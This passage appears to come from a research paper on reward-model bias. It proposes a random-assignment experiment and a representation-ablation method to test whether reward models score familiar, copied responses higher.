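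The researchers could solve this problem with random assignment. They could take extra prompts with two responses each, train the network to copy one of the two at random, and leave these pairs out of the ranking loss. Any consistent difference in score between the copied and uncopied responses would then be an effect of copying. This test could use the same models with little extra work, and it would test the central claim of the familiarity hypothesis without relying on counterfactual memorisation. One version of the training should include repeated passes, so that the ranked pairs can teach the reward head to use familiarity as a signal.

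If copied responses did score higher, a technique from Fein and colleagues could help explain why. They average the hidden representations of two groups of responses, take the difference as a direction, and remove that direction from the representation before the reward head uses it. The two groups here would be copied and uncopied responses. If the reward model relies on familiarity, removing the direction should lower accuracy more on training pairs than on new ones. Finding no such difference would be less informative, because the method worked for length but not for more complicated biases, and familiarity may not lie along a single direction.
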